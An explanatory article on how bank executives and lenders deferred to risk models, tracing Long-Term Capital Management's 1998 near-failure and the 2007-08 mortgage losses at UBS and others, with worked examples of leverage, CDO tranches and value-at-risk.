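# Executive deference to quantitative models in Long-Term Capital Management and the 2008 crisis

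## Leverage, mortgage securities and the chain from trader to board

Executive deference to quantitative models occurs when people who run or lend to financial firms act on a model's output without checking it independently. Some trust the model, some lack the knowledge to test it, and some find its answer convenient. Most of these models are risk models, which use data about markets and a firm's positions (what it owns, owes and has contracted to pay) to estimate possible losses or what a security is worth.

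Most of the evidence comes from two episodes. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a Connecticut hedge fund, nearly failed. A hedge fund is a private investment partnership for wealthy individuals and institutions, and its losses normally affect only its investors. But LTCM had borrowed so heavily that its failure might have spread to other firms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* explains. In 2007 and 2008 some of the world's largest banks each lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities that rating agencies and the banks' own models had treated as almost risk-free.

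### Borrowed money and market prices

Suppose a firm has capital of 4, which is its owners' money, and borrows 96 to buy assets worth 100. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is 25 to 1. A 4 percent rise in the assets doubles the owners' money, while a 4 percent fall eliminates it, because the firm then has assets of 96 against debts of 96.

If assets fall only to 98, capital drops to 2 and leverage rises to 49 to 1 without the firm buying anything. To get back to 25 to 1, the firm has to sell assets worth 48, probably into the same market that has just dropped. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by American financial regulators, put LTCM's ratio at more than 25 to 1. Most of the hedge funds that reported to regulators were below 2 to 1.

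The same report also defines leverage as economic risk relative to capital. Anyone can calculate the balance-sheet ratio from a firm's accounts, but this second measure requires a model to estimate how risky the assets are. A firm that monitors only its estimated risk can let its balance sheet grow very large, as long as the model assigns little risk to the new assets. The Swiss bank UBS did roughly this. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the bank never regarded the size of its balance sheet as a relevant measure of its risk appetite, and it set no hard limits on growth until mid-2007.

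Trading firms do much of their borrowing against collateral. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm sells a bond for cash and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan secured by the bond. The lender advances a little less than the bond is worth, and that gap limits the borrower's leverage. A gap of 4 on a bond worth 100, for example, allows leverage of 25 to 1. Lender and borrower then revalue the bond at current market prices, which is called marking to market. If the price has fallen, the lender can demand more collateral. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets credited marking to market with making losses hard to hide, but warned that a highly leveraged firm may have very little time to find the cash to meet these demands. The lender can still lose money despite holding collateral, because the price can drop further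 between the borrower's default and the sale of the bond.

Repo lenders can also decline to renew their loans. Ralph Cioffi, who ran two Bear Stearns hedge funds that held mostly mortgage securities, told the official American inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, that the repo market "functioned fine up until one day it just didn't function." *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the commission's 2011 report, quotes him.

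A derivative is a contract whose value depends on some other asset. Firms use derivatives to speculate or to hedge, which means taking a position that should gain when another one loses. The credit default swap is the most important derivative for understanding the mortgage crisis. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if a named borrower or security fails to pay. A bank that buys a swap on a bond it owns transfers the bond's default risk to the seller, but then depends on the seller, its counterparty, being able to pay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff report *Credit Derivatives and Mortgage-Related Credit Derivatives* (2010) describes this trade. The hedge is weakest when one event hurts both the bond and the seller. UBS bought protection on mortgage securities from specialist insurers whose finances worsened as those securities fell in value, and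 the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had left this link out of its assessment of the insurers.

### From home loans to CDOs

A lender makes mortgages and sells them to a securities firm. The firm pools thousands of them and issues bonds that pay investors from the borrowers' monthly instalments. These bonds are asset-backed securities, and the issuer divides them into classes, or tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. The example below uses a pool of 100 with three tranches, whose sizes are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

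| Tranche | Size | Pool loses 5 | Pool loses 15 | Pool loses 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (loses last) | 70 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Mezzanine | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Equity (loses first) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Holders of the equity tranche absorb the first losses, so they earn the most while losses stay low. Senior holders accept a low return and are repaid in full unless losses exceed 30 of the 100.

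Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's sell credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a security is to pay in full. AAA is the highest rating, and BBB is the lowest that still counts as investment grade. Senior mortgage tranches were rated AAA and sold easily. The BBB tranches did not, so bankers created demand for them. *The CDO Machine* describes how bankers bought the lower-rated tranches of many mortgage securities, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches. The result was a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), specifically an ABS CDO, because its pool consisted of asset-backed securities. The agencies rated most of the new securities AAA, although the tranches in the pool were largely rated BBB and A.

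The justification was that diversification made it unlikely for one BBB security to go bad at the same time as another. The invented pool shows how much the CDO's safety depends on this assumption. Suppose a CDO buys the mezzanine tranches of many such pools and is divided 70, 20 and 10 as before. If a quarter of the pools lose 30 each and the rest lose less than 10, a quarter of the CDO's assets are worthless, but its equity and mezzanine holders absorb the whole loss. If every pool loses 30, every mezzanine tranche is worthless and the CDO's senior holders lose everything, even though the senior holders of the original mortgage pools lose nothing.

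When all the pools move together, the CDO's senior tranche starts taking losses once mortgage losses pass 16 percent, and it is worthless at 30 percent. Its safety therefore depends on default correlation, the tendency of debts to default together, which has to be estimated with a model because mortgage files don't show it.

Investors still bought ABS CDOs in large volumes. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff estimated that issuers sold $22 billion of them in 2003 and $217 billion in 2006.

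Many CDOs had a super-senior tranche at the top, ranking above another tranche that already had an AAA rating. The idea came from corporate lending. The staff report describes a deal from the late 1990s in which the bank that had made the loans bore the first 1.5 percent of losses, outside investors bore losses between 1.5 and 7 percent, and JP Morgan, as super-senior counterparty, bore anything beyond. In ABS CDOs built from swaps, the super-senior tranche made up 70 to 80 percent of the structure.

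Super-senior tranches paid very little because everyone thought they were virtually free of risk. Few outside investors wanted them, so the banks that arranged CDOs kept the tranches themselves. UBS had about $50 billion of them when the crisis began. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission explains that the return on each dollar was so thin that the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale. The belief that the tranches were safe thus pushed the bank toward a huge holding. The regulator also objected to treating an AAA rating on a CDO as equal to one on a government or corporate bond, since the tranches that shield a CDO's top layer can erode suddenly in a bad market.

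### Who stood between a position and the board

Titles and duties varied by firm, but the chain in a large bank was roughly as follows. Traders took the positions and could be expected to know what they held, what it had cost and who might buy it. Quants, the specialists who built and maintained the models, knew the equations, data and assumptions, but not necessarily whether the market would keep behaving as it had in the data. Risk managers worked outside the trading business and compared its positions with limits, so they had to understand how to read a risk measure and what it left out. The chief risk officer added up exposures across the desks and explained them to non-specialists.

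It is fair to expect a chief executive to know the firm's largest holdings, how they make money and what happens if the estimate of their risk is wrong, but not to rederive a pricing model. Directors, many of them outsiders with other jobs, relied on papers from management when they decided how much risk the firm should take overall. No model could make that decision for them. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets said that how much estimated risk a firm can safely bear for each dollar of capital ultimately depends on its managers' judgment.

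UBS is the best-documented case of this chain failing without anyone lying. The desk that built up the super-senior holdings relied on the bank's risk control, which it presumed was strong. Risk control gave too much weight to the rating agencies' AAA rating. That error passed into every measure further up the chain, including the statistical models, stress tests and written reports on which senior management based its decisions.

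Everyday pressures at the bank made the problem worse. Trading desks wanted quick, favorable answers and found the checks tedious, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission observed a tendency to carry them out as sparingly as possible. For one type of hedge, the approval process started only after the bank held the tranches. The board wanted the investment bank to overtake its rivals while the group stayed cautious.

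The regulator found no evidence that the controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. It based this finding on the bank's inquiry, its own inquiries and discussions with the people responsible, and it published only a summary. The finding is better evidence of how information moved through the bank than of what individuals thought.

### Three situations that deference covers

An executive may see a model's output without being able to follow how the model produced it. The Senior Supervisors Group, which brings together regulators from five countries, reviewed eleven large banks and securities firms. Its report, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), states that some had made strategic decisions to keep super-senior exposures far larger than their understanding of the risks could justify. Those decisions imply that the firms knew about the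 exposures but had no means of judging the risk estimates that came with them.

Elsewhere, executives never saw the position because reports left out positions that the model rated as safe. UBS treated its super-senior tranches as "VaR neutral," meaning that they added nothing to value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. The tranches therefore appeared to carry no risk and were left out of key internal reports. Those reports also omitted anything that the bank considered hedged, even where the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. Citigroup's former chief executive Charles Prince said in testimony quoted by HousingWire that $40 billion of AAA securities "would not in any way have excited my attention" even if someone had brought them to him.

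Some leaders could have asked questions but did not. UBS's top executives relied mainly on stress tests to judge risk. A stress test estimates losses in an imagined bad scenario, and the executives needed no mathematics to ask whether the scenario was bad enough. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the scenarios sufficiently. The bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. In its own account, UBS faulted the investment bank's senior managers for failing to demand risk assessments from the CDO teams, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. By most accounts, LTCM's lenders also gave the fund minimal scrutiny, and they accepted limited disclosure because of its partners' reputations, its past returns and the money to be made from dealing with it.

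The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clearer explanation of the model helps an executive who cannot follow it, but not one whose reports omit the position. That executive needs a plain list of the largest holdings before hedges are deducted. Neither remedy does much for an executive who would rather not know. He may be using the model as strategic cover, either to justify a decision he wanted for other reasons or to avoid blame if it goes wrong. The three cases are hard to tell apart from outside, and an executive who chose not to ask has a strong incentive to claim later that he was not told.

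### 1998 and 2007–08 in outline

- **August 17, 1998.** Russia devalues the ruble and declares a moratorium on debt payments. Investors around the world rush into the safest assets.
- **End of August 1998.** LTCM's capital is $2.3 billion, less than half of what it was in January.
- **September 23, 1998.** Fourteen financial firms, in talks that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosts, agree to take over 90 percent of the fund. They put in about $3.6 billion.
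- **Late 2006 to mid-2007.** Some banks cut back their mortgage business. UBS adds to its super-senior holdings.
- **Summer 2007.** Cioffi's two funds at Bear Stearns fail. In August, UBS grasps the extent of its own exposure.
- **April 1, 2008.** UBS announces about $19 billion of new write-downs and its chairman, Marcel Ospel, steps down. The Associated Press' *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008) gives a nine-month total of $37.4 billion, the largest of any bank to that date.
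- **September 2008.** The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. A day later the Federal Reserve rescues American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had sold credit default swaps on super-senior tranches.

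## How value-at-risk is calculated and what it leaves out

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a cutoff between ordinary losses and rare ones, and it does not depend on how large the rare ones are. A holding as large as UBS's super-senior tranches can therefore add nothing to VaR, even when VaR is calculated correctly.

To define it exactly, let L be the portfolio's loss over a chosen period, with a gain counting as a negative loss. The 99 percent VaR is the smallest amount that L has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding:

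VaR(99%) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 0.01

Value-at-risk is the loss that a firm expects to exceed with a chosen probability over a chosen period. Statisticians call this cutoff a quantile of the loss distribution, the full range of possible losses with their probabilities. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, points out that the models hold the portfolio fixed over the whole period, which favors a short period for a firm that trades every day. Large banks chose different probabilities. According to Glasserman (1999), in *Value at Risk (A)*, Chase reported the one-day loss it expected to exceed on 1 day in 100, while Goldman Sachs focused on the one-day loss it expected to exceed once a year, or on about 0.4 percent of trading days.

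### Three ways to calculate it

All three standard methods start from the firm's current positions and a set of risk factors, meaning the interest rates, exchange rates and other prices that affect the value of those positions. They differ in how they use past market data to estimate a distribution of losses.

The variance-covariance method needs the firm's exposure to each factor, the volatility (standard deviation) of each factor and the correlations between them. For two positions whose daily results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the portfolio is

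σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The same rule applies to thousands of positions. The method then assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, in which a loss of more than 2.326 standard deviations occurs 1 percent of the time. A portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million therefore has a one-day 99 percent VaR of 2.326 × $10 million, or about $23 million. This calculation omits the average daily gain, which is usually too small to matter.

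J.P. Morgan helped spread this method in the mid-1990s by giving away its RiskMetrics system, along with estimated volatilities and correlations. The calculation is quick, but it assumes that a position's value changes in proportion to the risk factor. Options don't behave this way. An option to buy a share at a fixed price may be worth very little until the share approaches that price, and then gain value rapidly. Glasserman notes that J.P. Morgan stated from the start that RiskMetrics was not suitable for portfolios with options.

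Historical simulation applies each past day's market moves to the firm's current portfolio and ranks the resulting gains and losses, without assuming that they follow a bell curve. With 500 past days, the 99 percent VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because the five larger losses make up 1 percent of the sample.

In *Risk Management for Alternative Investments*, Jorion (2012) calculates the one-day VaR of a $4 billion bet against the Japanese yen, using exchange rates from 1999 to 2008. At the 95 percent level, historical simulation gives $42.4 million and the bell curve gives $43.7 million. At 99 percent, the figures are $75.3 million and $61.8 million. The two methods differ much more on the 1-in-100 loss than on the 1-in-20 loss because extreme moves in the yen were more common than the bell curve implies.

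Jorion calls historical simulation the most widely used method. It can handle options because it reprices every position for every past day in the sample. Its main assumption is that the sample period, typically one to four years, is a fair guide to the future.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, an analyst specifies a joint probability distribution for all the risk factors. A computer draws thousands or millions of random market moves from it and reprices the portfolio each time. This is the most flexible method, since the analyst can choose a distribution with more extreme moves than the bell curve or with volatility that changes over time. It is also the slowest, and mistakes in the specification are harder to spot. An executive who doubts the result can't ask which past day produced the loss, as they could with a historical simulation.

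### From one day to ten

International rules that took effect at the end of 1997 based banks' capital for market risk on a ten-day VaR. Banks could calculate it by multiplying their one-day VaR by the square root of 10. This method assumes that each day's result is independent of the others and equally volatile, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10, or about 3.16, times the standard deviation. In the example above, the one-day VaR of $23 million becomes a ten-day VaR of about $74 million.

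The rule understates risk when losses tend to follow losses. If the correlation between one day's result and the next is 0.2, Jorion's correction raises the ten-day figure to about $88 million.

*Converting 1-Day Volatility to h-Day Volatility* identifies a different fault in the rule, which exaggerates how much long-period volatility varies. A firm that scales up its latest daily estimate assumes that volatility will stay at that level for the next ten days, although it tends to drift back toward its average. The firm therefore projects too much volatility after a turbulent day and too little after a quiet one.

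### A billion-dollar loss with a VaR of zero

Suppose a position has a 0.5 percent chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. Because the chance of any loss is below 1 percent, the 99 percent VaR is zero. It would still be zero if the possible loss were $10 billion.

Suppose a firm holds three such positions, and they fail independently. The chance that none fails is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 98.5 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 1.5 percent. Zero no longer meets the definition of VaR, so VaR rises to $1 billion.

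Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases, does reflect the risk of the single position. The position loses $1 billion in half of those cases and nothing in the other half, so the average is $500 million.

| Holding | Chance of any loss | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position that can lose $1 billion | 0.5% | 0 | $500 million |
| Two independent positions of this kind | just under 1% | 0 | $1 billion |
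| Three independent positions of this kind | about 1.5% | $1 billion | about $1.01 billion |
| One position that can lose $3 billion | 0.5% | 0 | $1.5 billion |

The last two rows have the same average loss, but a trader with a VaR limit would be better off putting everything into the single large bet. Heath warned in a talk abstract, *Coherent Measures of Risk*, that using VaR can discourage diversification in this way. He had also co-written a paper of the same name (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which set out four properties that a measure of risk should have. VaR lacks one of these, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. In the table, three positions with a VaR of zero combine into a portfolio with a VaR of $1 billion.

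Scaling the one-day VaR up to ten days still misses the risk. If the chance of failure on any one day is 0.5 percent, the one-day VaR is zero, and multiplying it by √10 gives a ten-day VaR of zero. But the chance of failure at some point in ten days is almost 5 percent, so the true ten-day VaR is $1 billion.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) give a milder example than the one above in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*. An asset normally fluctuates mildly but has a 0.9 percent chance of a sudden loss of 10. Its 99 percent VaR is 3.1, but an equal mix of two independent assets of this kind has a VaR of 4.9. They also show mathematically that VaR is subadditive for most assets at sufficiently low probabilities, even when extreme losses are much more common than the bell curve implies. They conclude that this flaw alone is no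 reason to replace VaR with something more complicated.

Their exceptions are assets whose prices usually barely move but occasionally jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate, a risky short-term bond or certain options. A super-senior tranche looks more like these assets than like an ordinary share, since it pays a small, steady return unless losses in the pool get very large.

Expected shortfall is harder to test against actual results than value-at-risk, which Daníelsson and colleagues cite as an important reason why few firms had adopted such alternatives by 2005. It also depends on the estimated probability of loss. If the estimated chance of losing the $1 billion is 0.05 percent instead of 0.5 percent, expected shortfall drops from $500 million to $50 million. A firm that badly underestimates the chance of default can therefore get a reassuringly low figure from either measure.

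### Quiet markets, stale prices and shifting correlations

Even for ordinary assets, extreme losses are hard to estimate. Hendricks tested twelve versions of the variance-covariance and historical methods on 1,000 randomly chosen currency portfolios, using exchange rates from 1983 to 1994. For eleven of the twelve, the 99 percent VaR covered, on average, only 98.2 to 98.8 percent of daily results.

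Most of these estimates would have had to be 10 to 15 percent higher to cover the full 99 percent of outcomes. Losses beyond VaR were typically 30 to 40 percent larger than the VaR figure, and the largest in the twelve years was about 2.5 times that figure. Statisticians say a distribution with so many extreme results has fat tails. Options would have made VaR even harder to estimate, but the portfolios contained none.

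Choosing which past data to use involves a trade-off. The only version that reached 99 percent coverage used five years of history, but its VaR had almost no correlation with the size of later gains and losses, so it was nearly useless for telling a calm month from a dangerous one. Versions that relied on recent data tracked changes in risk better, but their estimates were less stable.

A common compromise gives more weight to recent days. Each day's variance estimate might combine 94 percent of the previous estimate with 6 percent of the square of the latest market move, so it responds to a shock only after the shock has happened. If estimated volatility is 1 percent and the market then moves by 3 percent, the new volatility estimate is 1.22 percent.

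A firm that calculated VaR at the end of 2006 from the past year of data would have found very little risk. Jorion estimates that the daily volatility of the S&P 500 share index was below 1 percent in the quiet years from 2004 to 2006 and rose above 5 percent after Lehman Brothers failed. A VaR based on 1 percent volatility would have been about a fifth of what the later conditions required.

Assets that rarely trade create another problem, because their recorded prices lag behind their true values. Suppose a bond rises steadily from 100 to 110 in one month and stays there the next, but it trades only in the middle of each month, at 105 and then at 110. The true monthly returns are 10 percent and zero, while the recorded returns are both about 5 percent. The bond therefore looks less volatile and less closely linked to other markets than it is.

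This distortion can be large. Measured in the usual way, private equity funds had an annual volatility of 11.7 percent from 1994 to 2008, well below the 16.8 percent of American shares. Jorion's correction for the lag raised the private equity figure to 16.2 percent. The correction still doesn't account for a borrower having to sell such assets in a hurry, when a large sale can push the price far below the last one recorded.

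Correlations matter most for hedged portfolios. Suppose a firm owns one bond and has bet against a similar one, and each position has a daily standard deviation of $10 million. If the two bonds' prices have a correlation of 0.95, most gains and losses cancel out, and the formula for two positions gives a one-day 99 percent VaR of about $7 million. If the correlation falls to 0.5, VaR rises to $23 million, the same as for either position alone, even though the firm has not traded and neither bond has become more volatile.

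### Counting the days when losses exceed VaR

A firm can backtest its VaR by comparing each day's estimate with the profit or loss that followed. A day with a loss greater than VaR is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate 99 percent VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

The Basle (now Basel) Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, turned this count into a rule. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) places a bank with up to four exceptions a year in a green zone, where supervisors normally take no action. Five to nine exceptions put the bank in a yellow zone, where supervisors generally raise its capital requirement unless it can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

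The test is weak because exceptions are rare and it covers only one year. An accurate model produces five or more exceptions by chance 10.8 percent of the time. A model that covers only 98 percent of results falls in the green zone 43.9 percent of the time, and one that covers only 97 percent does so 12.8 percent of the time. If losses follow the bell curve, the correct VaR is nearly 25 percent higher than the 97 percent model's figure.

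These calculations also assume that exceptions are independent, but in a crisis exceptions tend to cluster. The Basle Committee accepted that no VaR model is immune to a sudden change in how markets behave.

Counting exceptions also leaves out their size. The position with a 0.5 percent chance of losing $1 billion each day has a reported VaR of zero, which would pass the test about 99 percent of the time because the loss occurs less often than the permitted 1 day in 100. The bank could lose $1 billion on four separate days in a year and stay in the green zone. The committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above VaR than about narrow misses, but it left this to their judgment, and the size of a loss did not affect the count.

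Backtesting remains part of the international rules. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2022, also covers tests of individual trading desks.

### The case for VaR

VaR's defenders argue that many of these criticisms mistake its purpose. In a 1996 research report that Glasserman quotes, Goldman Sachs described its VaR as "a regularly occurring event with which we should be comfortable" rather than a worst case. Chase used VaR for everyday conditions and stress tests for abnormal ones.

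Regulators also added a margin by setting the capital charge at no less than three times a bank's average ten-day VaR over the previous 60 business days. A VaR that stayed at $74 million would therefore require about $221 million of capital. In 1998, losses at some institutions exceeded VaR. Jorion responded in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* that firms should expect this to happen with some regularity, and he found it "somewhat astonishing" that VaR might have given anyone a false sense of security.

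With the older measures, a firm could measure how sensitive its bonds were to interest rates and its shares to the stock market, but it could not add the two together. VaR expresses both in dollars and takes diversification into account. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997) expected the models' output to let supervisors and investors compare risk over time and across institutions.

Comparing a firm's VaR figures over time is easier to defend than comparing figures between firms, provided the firm keeps its method unchanged. Hendricks found that two standard methods could easily produce figures 30 to 50 percent apart for the same portfolio on the same day. Still, a VaR figure published every day is a prediction that others can check, even if the test is weak, unlike a manager's assurance that risks are under control.

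Some advocates of VaR described it in words that suggest a worst case, which makes it harder to accept that nobody meant it as one. J.P. Morgan's technical manual for RiskMetrics defined VaR as a measure of "the maximum potential change in value of a portfolio." Jorion explains his yen example by saying that, under normal market conditions, the most the position can lose in a day is about $42 million at the 95 percent confidence level. A busy reader could easily miss the qualifications about market conditions and confidence level. In his simulation, the loss exceeded $42 million on about one day in 20, and on five days it was more than $120 million.

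## Long-Term Capital Management's trades, models and leverage

The people who ran LTCM knew the limits of value-at-risk unusually well. John Meriwether, its founder, had led the bond arbitrage group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, economists who had helped develop option pricing theory. From February 1994 the fund looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart for reasons that seemed temporary.

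### A convergence trade, step by step

A newly issued American government bond usually costs slightly more than an almost identical bond issued a little earlier, because some investors pay extra for a bond that is easier to sell quickly. The premium fades once the government issues a newer bond. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of a 2006 book on financial models, describes trading on this price difference as one of the simple trades that Meriwether's group started with. The example below uses invented prices.

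The older bond costs 99 and the newer one 100. The fund buys the older bond with 97 borrowed from a repo lender and 2 of its own. It also borrows the newer bond, sells it for 100 and leaves the cash with the bond's owner as security. The fund holds another 2 in reserve, so the trade ties up 4 of its capital. If the two prices meet, the fund sells the older bond, buys back the newer one to return it, and keeps the difference of 1. That is about 1 percent of the bond's price but 25 percent of the capital tied up, before borrowing costs.

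| What happens | Older bond | Newer bond | Gain or loss | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 99 | 99 | +1 | 5 |
| The gap closes while all bonds fall | 95 | 95 | +1 | 5 |
| The gap widens to 3 | 97 | 100 | −2 | 2 |
| The gap widens to 5 | 95 | 100 | −4 | 0 |

When bond prices fall generally, the fund's gain on the bond it has sold offsets its loss on the bond it owns, but the fund loses money if the gap between the two prices widens. At a gap of 3, the lender's demands for collateral have used up the reserve. At a gap of 5, the capital is gone and the fund has to close the trade, even if the gap would have vanished a month later. The lender can also drain the fund's cash when prices haven't moved, by advancing 95 instead of 97, and LTCM set money aside for that.

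The fund's real trades had similar proportions. One used interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones. According to MacKenzie, a position of $5 billion required $100 million to $125 million of capital. It earned $35 million in eight months or less, which was 0.7 percent of the position and 28 to 35 percent of the capital.

LTCM also traded shares and share options. Royal Dutch and Shell were separately listed companies that shared the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio, yet Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell and bet against Royal Dutch. It also sold five-year options on share indexes, at prices that made sense only if the American market swung by 20 percent or more a year. The actual figure had been 10 to 13 percent for several years.

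### Less capital, same positions

Investors earned about 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20 percent in 1997. Eric Rosenfeld, a partner, told MacKenzie that good trades had become much harder to find. At the end of 1997 the fund returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets describes this as a decision to raise leverage.

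By August 31, 1998, LTCM had more than $125 billion in assets, nearly four times as much as the next largest hedge fund. It also had futures contracts of more than $500 billion, swaps of more than $750 billion, and options and other derivatives of more than $150 billion. These are notional amounts, which the parties use to calculate what they owe each other, and they are much larger than what the fund could lose.

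The Working Group's leverage figure of more than 25 to 1 is the fund's August assets divided by its January capital. The fund had only $2.3 billion of capital left at the end of August, which put its leverage at about 54 to 1.

MacKenzie notes that LTCM's leverage ratio in early 1998, about 27 to 1, was no higher than the average for the five largest American investment banks at the end of that year. The comparison slightly understates the fund's relative risk because, as the Working Group observes, a bank's trading desk can often fall back on its parent company's cash and income.

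### Sizing the portfolio by its estimated risk

The partners sized the portfolio by how much they expected its value to fluctuate. According to Feridun's *Value at Risk* (2005), they sought the highest expected return that kept the fund's estimated risk no greater than that of the American stock market, and set a target of $45 million for the standard deviation of daily results. If a trade's estimated volatility halved, the fund could therefore double the trade and still meet its target.

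Daily volatility of $45 million scales to about $714 million over a year of 252 trading days, or 15 percent of the fund's capital. Meriwether said LTCM's own risk model gave a similar figure, 14.5 percent. The fund had told investors to expect volatility of 20 percent.

The partners built safety margins into the model. One input was the dollar swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on swaps and the yield on government bonds. Its standard deviation in past data was about 12 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a year, but the partners used 15. Correlations between the fund's trades were 0.1 or less in five years of data, but the partners used about 0.3 in their analyses.

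They also tested the portfolio against a stock-market crash, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of European monetary union, and they bought what amounted to insurance against a default by Italy. Before the crisis, the fund's actual volatility was only 11 percent, so the model's risk estimate seemed too high.

### Jorion's reconstruction

In *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) reconstructed the fund's risk from public information. *Risk Budgeting*, a handbook that cites his paper, gives the standard deviation as $45 million a day, or $206 million a month after multiplying by √21 for the 21 trading days in a month.

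LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August 1998, about 8.7 times the estimated monthly standard deviation of $206 million. If monthly results followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, a loss of this size would occur about once in several million times the age of the universe, so it is far more likely that the estimate was wrong.

Feridun objects that the target assumed constant volatility, when volatility can easily double in turbulent times. Doubling it reduces the August loss to 4.4 standard deviations, which should still happen only about once in 13,000 years. The assumed correlations were also wrong. MacKenzie reports that correlations jumped to about 0.7 during the crisis. In a portfolio of thirteen equal trades (LTCM had thirteen major positions), a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the standard deviation by 43 percent. With both changes, the August loss is about 3 standard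 deviations, which would happen about once in 75 years under a normal distribution.

Jorion blames the fund's reliance on a short stretch of recent history and the concentration of its risks. He also argues that the partners measured risk with the same covariance matrix they used to choose positions. A covariance matrix is a table of how much each trade fluctuates and how closely it moves with every other trade. Any such table contains errors because it is estimated from a limited sample. A fund that looks for high returns at low risk will favor the trades whose risk the table understates. If it then uses the same table to measure the risk of the whole portfolio, the portfolio will look safer than it is.

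The effect shows up even in an example with only two unrelated trades. Each has a true standard deviation of 10, but by chance the data show 8 for one and 12 for the other. To minimize risk, the fund puts 69 percent of its money into the trade that looks safer. The combination then has an estimated standard deviation of 6.7, but its true standard deviation is 7.6. If the errors had been reversed, the fund would have favored the other trade and underestimated the combined risk by the same amount.

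Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004) prove in *Assessing the Risk in Sample Minimum Risk Portfolios* that when someone uses estimated covariances to build the portfolio with the lowest risk, its measured variance is on average below its true variance.

Jorion adds that this approach draws a fund toward trades that look like easy profits in recent data but are bets against extreme events. He gives the example of selling options, where the seller collects a premium up front and loses heavily if markets become turbulent. A few calm years therefore make the business look almost free of risk.

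He had to infer how the partners chose their trades, and MacKenzie's interviews only partly support his inference. Meriwether refused to enter a trade until he was satisfied that he knew why the price gap existed, and the risk model didn't simply copy past data. But these precautions don't remove the bias, because people who search by hand for trades with high returns and low measured risk will also tend to find trades whose risk they have measured badly.

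### August and September 1998

On Friday, August 21, four days after Russia's default, LTCM lost $550 million, about twelve times its daily standard deviation. Swap spreads widened sharply in the United States and Britain that day, and a merger the fund had bet on fell through. Nearly half the partners were out of the office, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporters Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle.

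The August losses alone did not ruin the fund, which still had about $4 billion in working capital, including an unused part of its credit lines, and needed only $2.1 billion of this to finance its positions. On September 2 Meriwether sent investors a letter that was on the internet within minutes. In it he reported the losses and invited them to put in more money because the price gaps were now so wide.

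Traders then marked down anything they thought LTCM might have to sell, in a process that resembled a bank run. The price of hurricane bonds, which pass insurers' storm losses on to investors, fell 20 percent on the day of the letter, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

The fund's counterparties also had a reason to value its contracts as unfavorably as they plausibly could, because this let them collect more collateral before the fund failed. LTCM could not easily prove them wrong because there was hardly any trading in the market. These valuations cost it about $1 billion on its index options, nearly half of its September losses.

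By September 21 the fund was at risk of defaulting within two days. LTCM estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties a combined $3 billion to $5 billion. Four of them began working on a joint rescue, paused on September 23 when another group of investors offered to buy the portfolio, and resumed when that offer fell through. The fourteen firms that eventually took over the fund supplied all the new money, which Feridun wrongly attributes to the Federal Reserve. The original partners and investors kept a stake worth about $400 million, and the new owners finished winding down the portfolio by December 1999.

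### Imitators with the same trades

MacKenzie accepts that Russia's default started the crisis, but he argues that imitation made it much worse for LTCM. Rivals knew how much Meriwether's group earned. Some worked out its trades and others found the same opportunities themselves, until banks and other hedge funds collectively held much of the same portfolio. When one firm sold, prices moved against the rest, and their losses forced some of them to sell too. Trades in oil shares and Italian bonds had almost nothing in common economically, but they could lose money at the same time because the same kinds of firm owned both.

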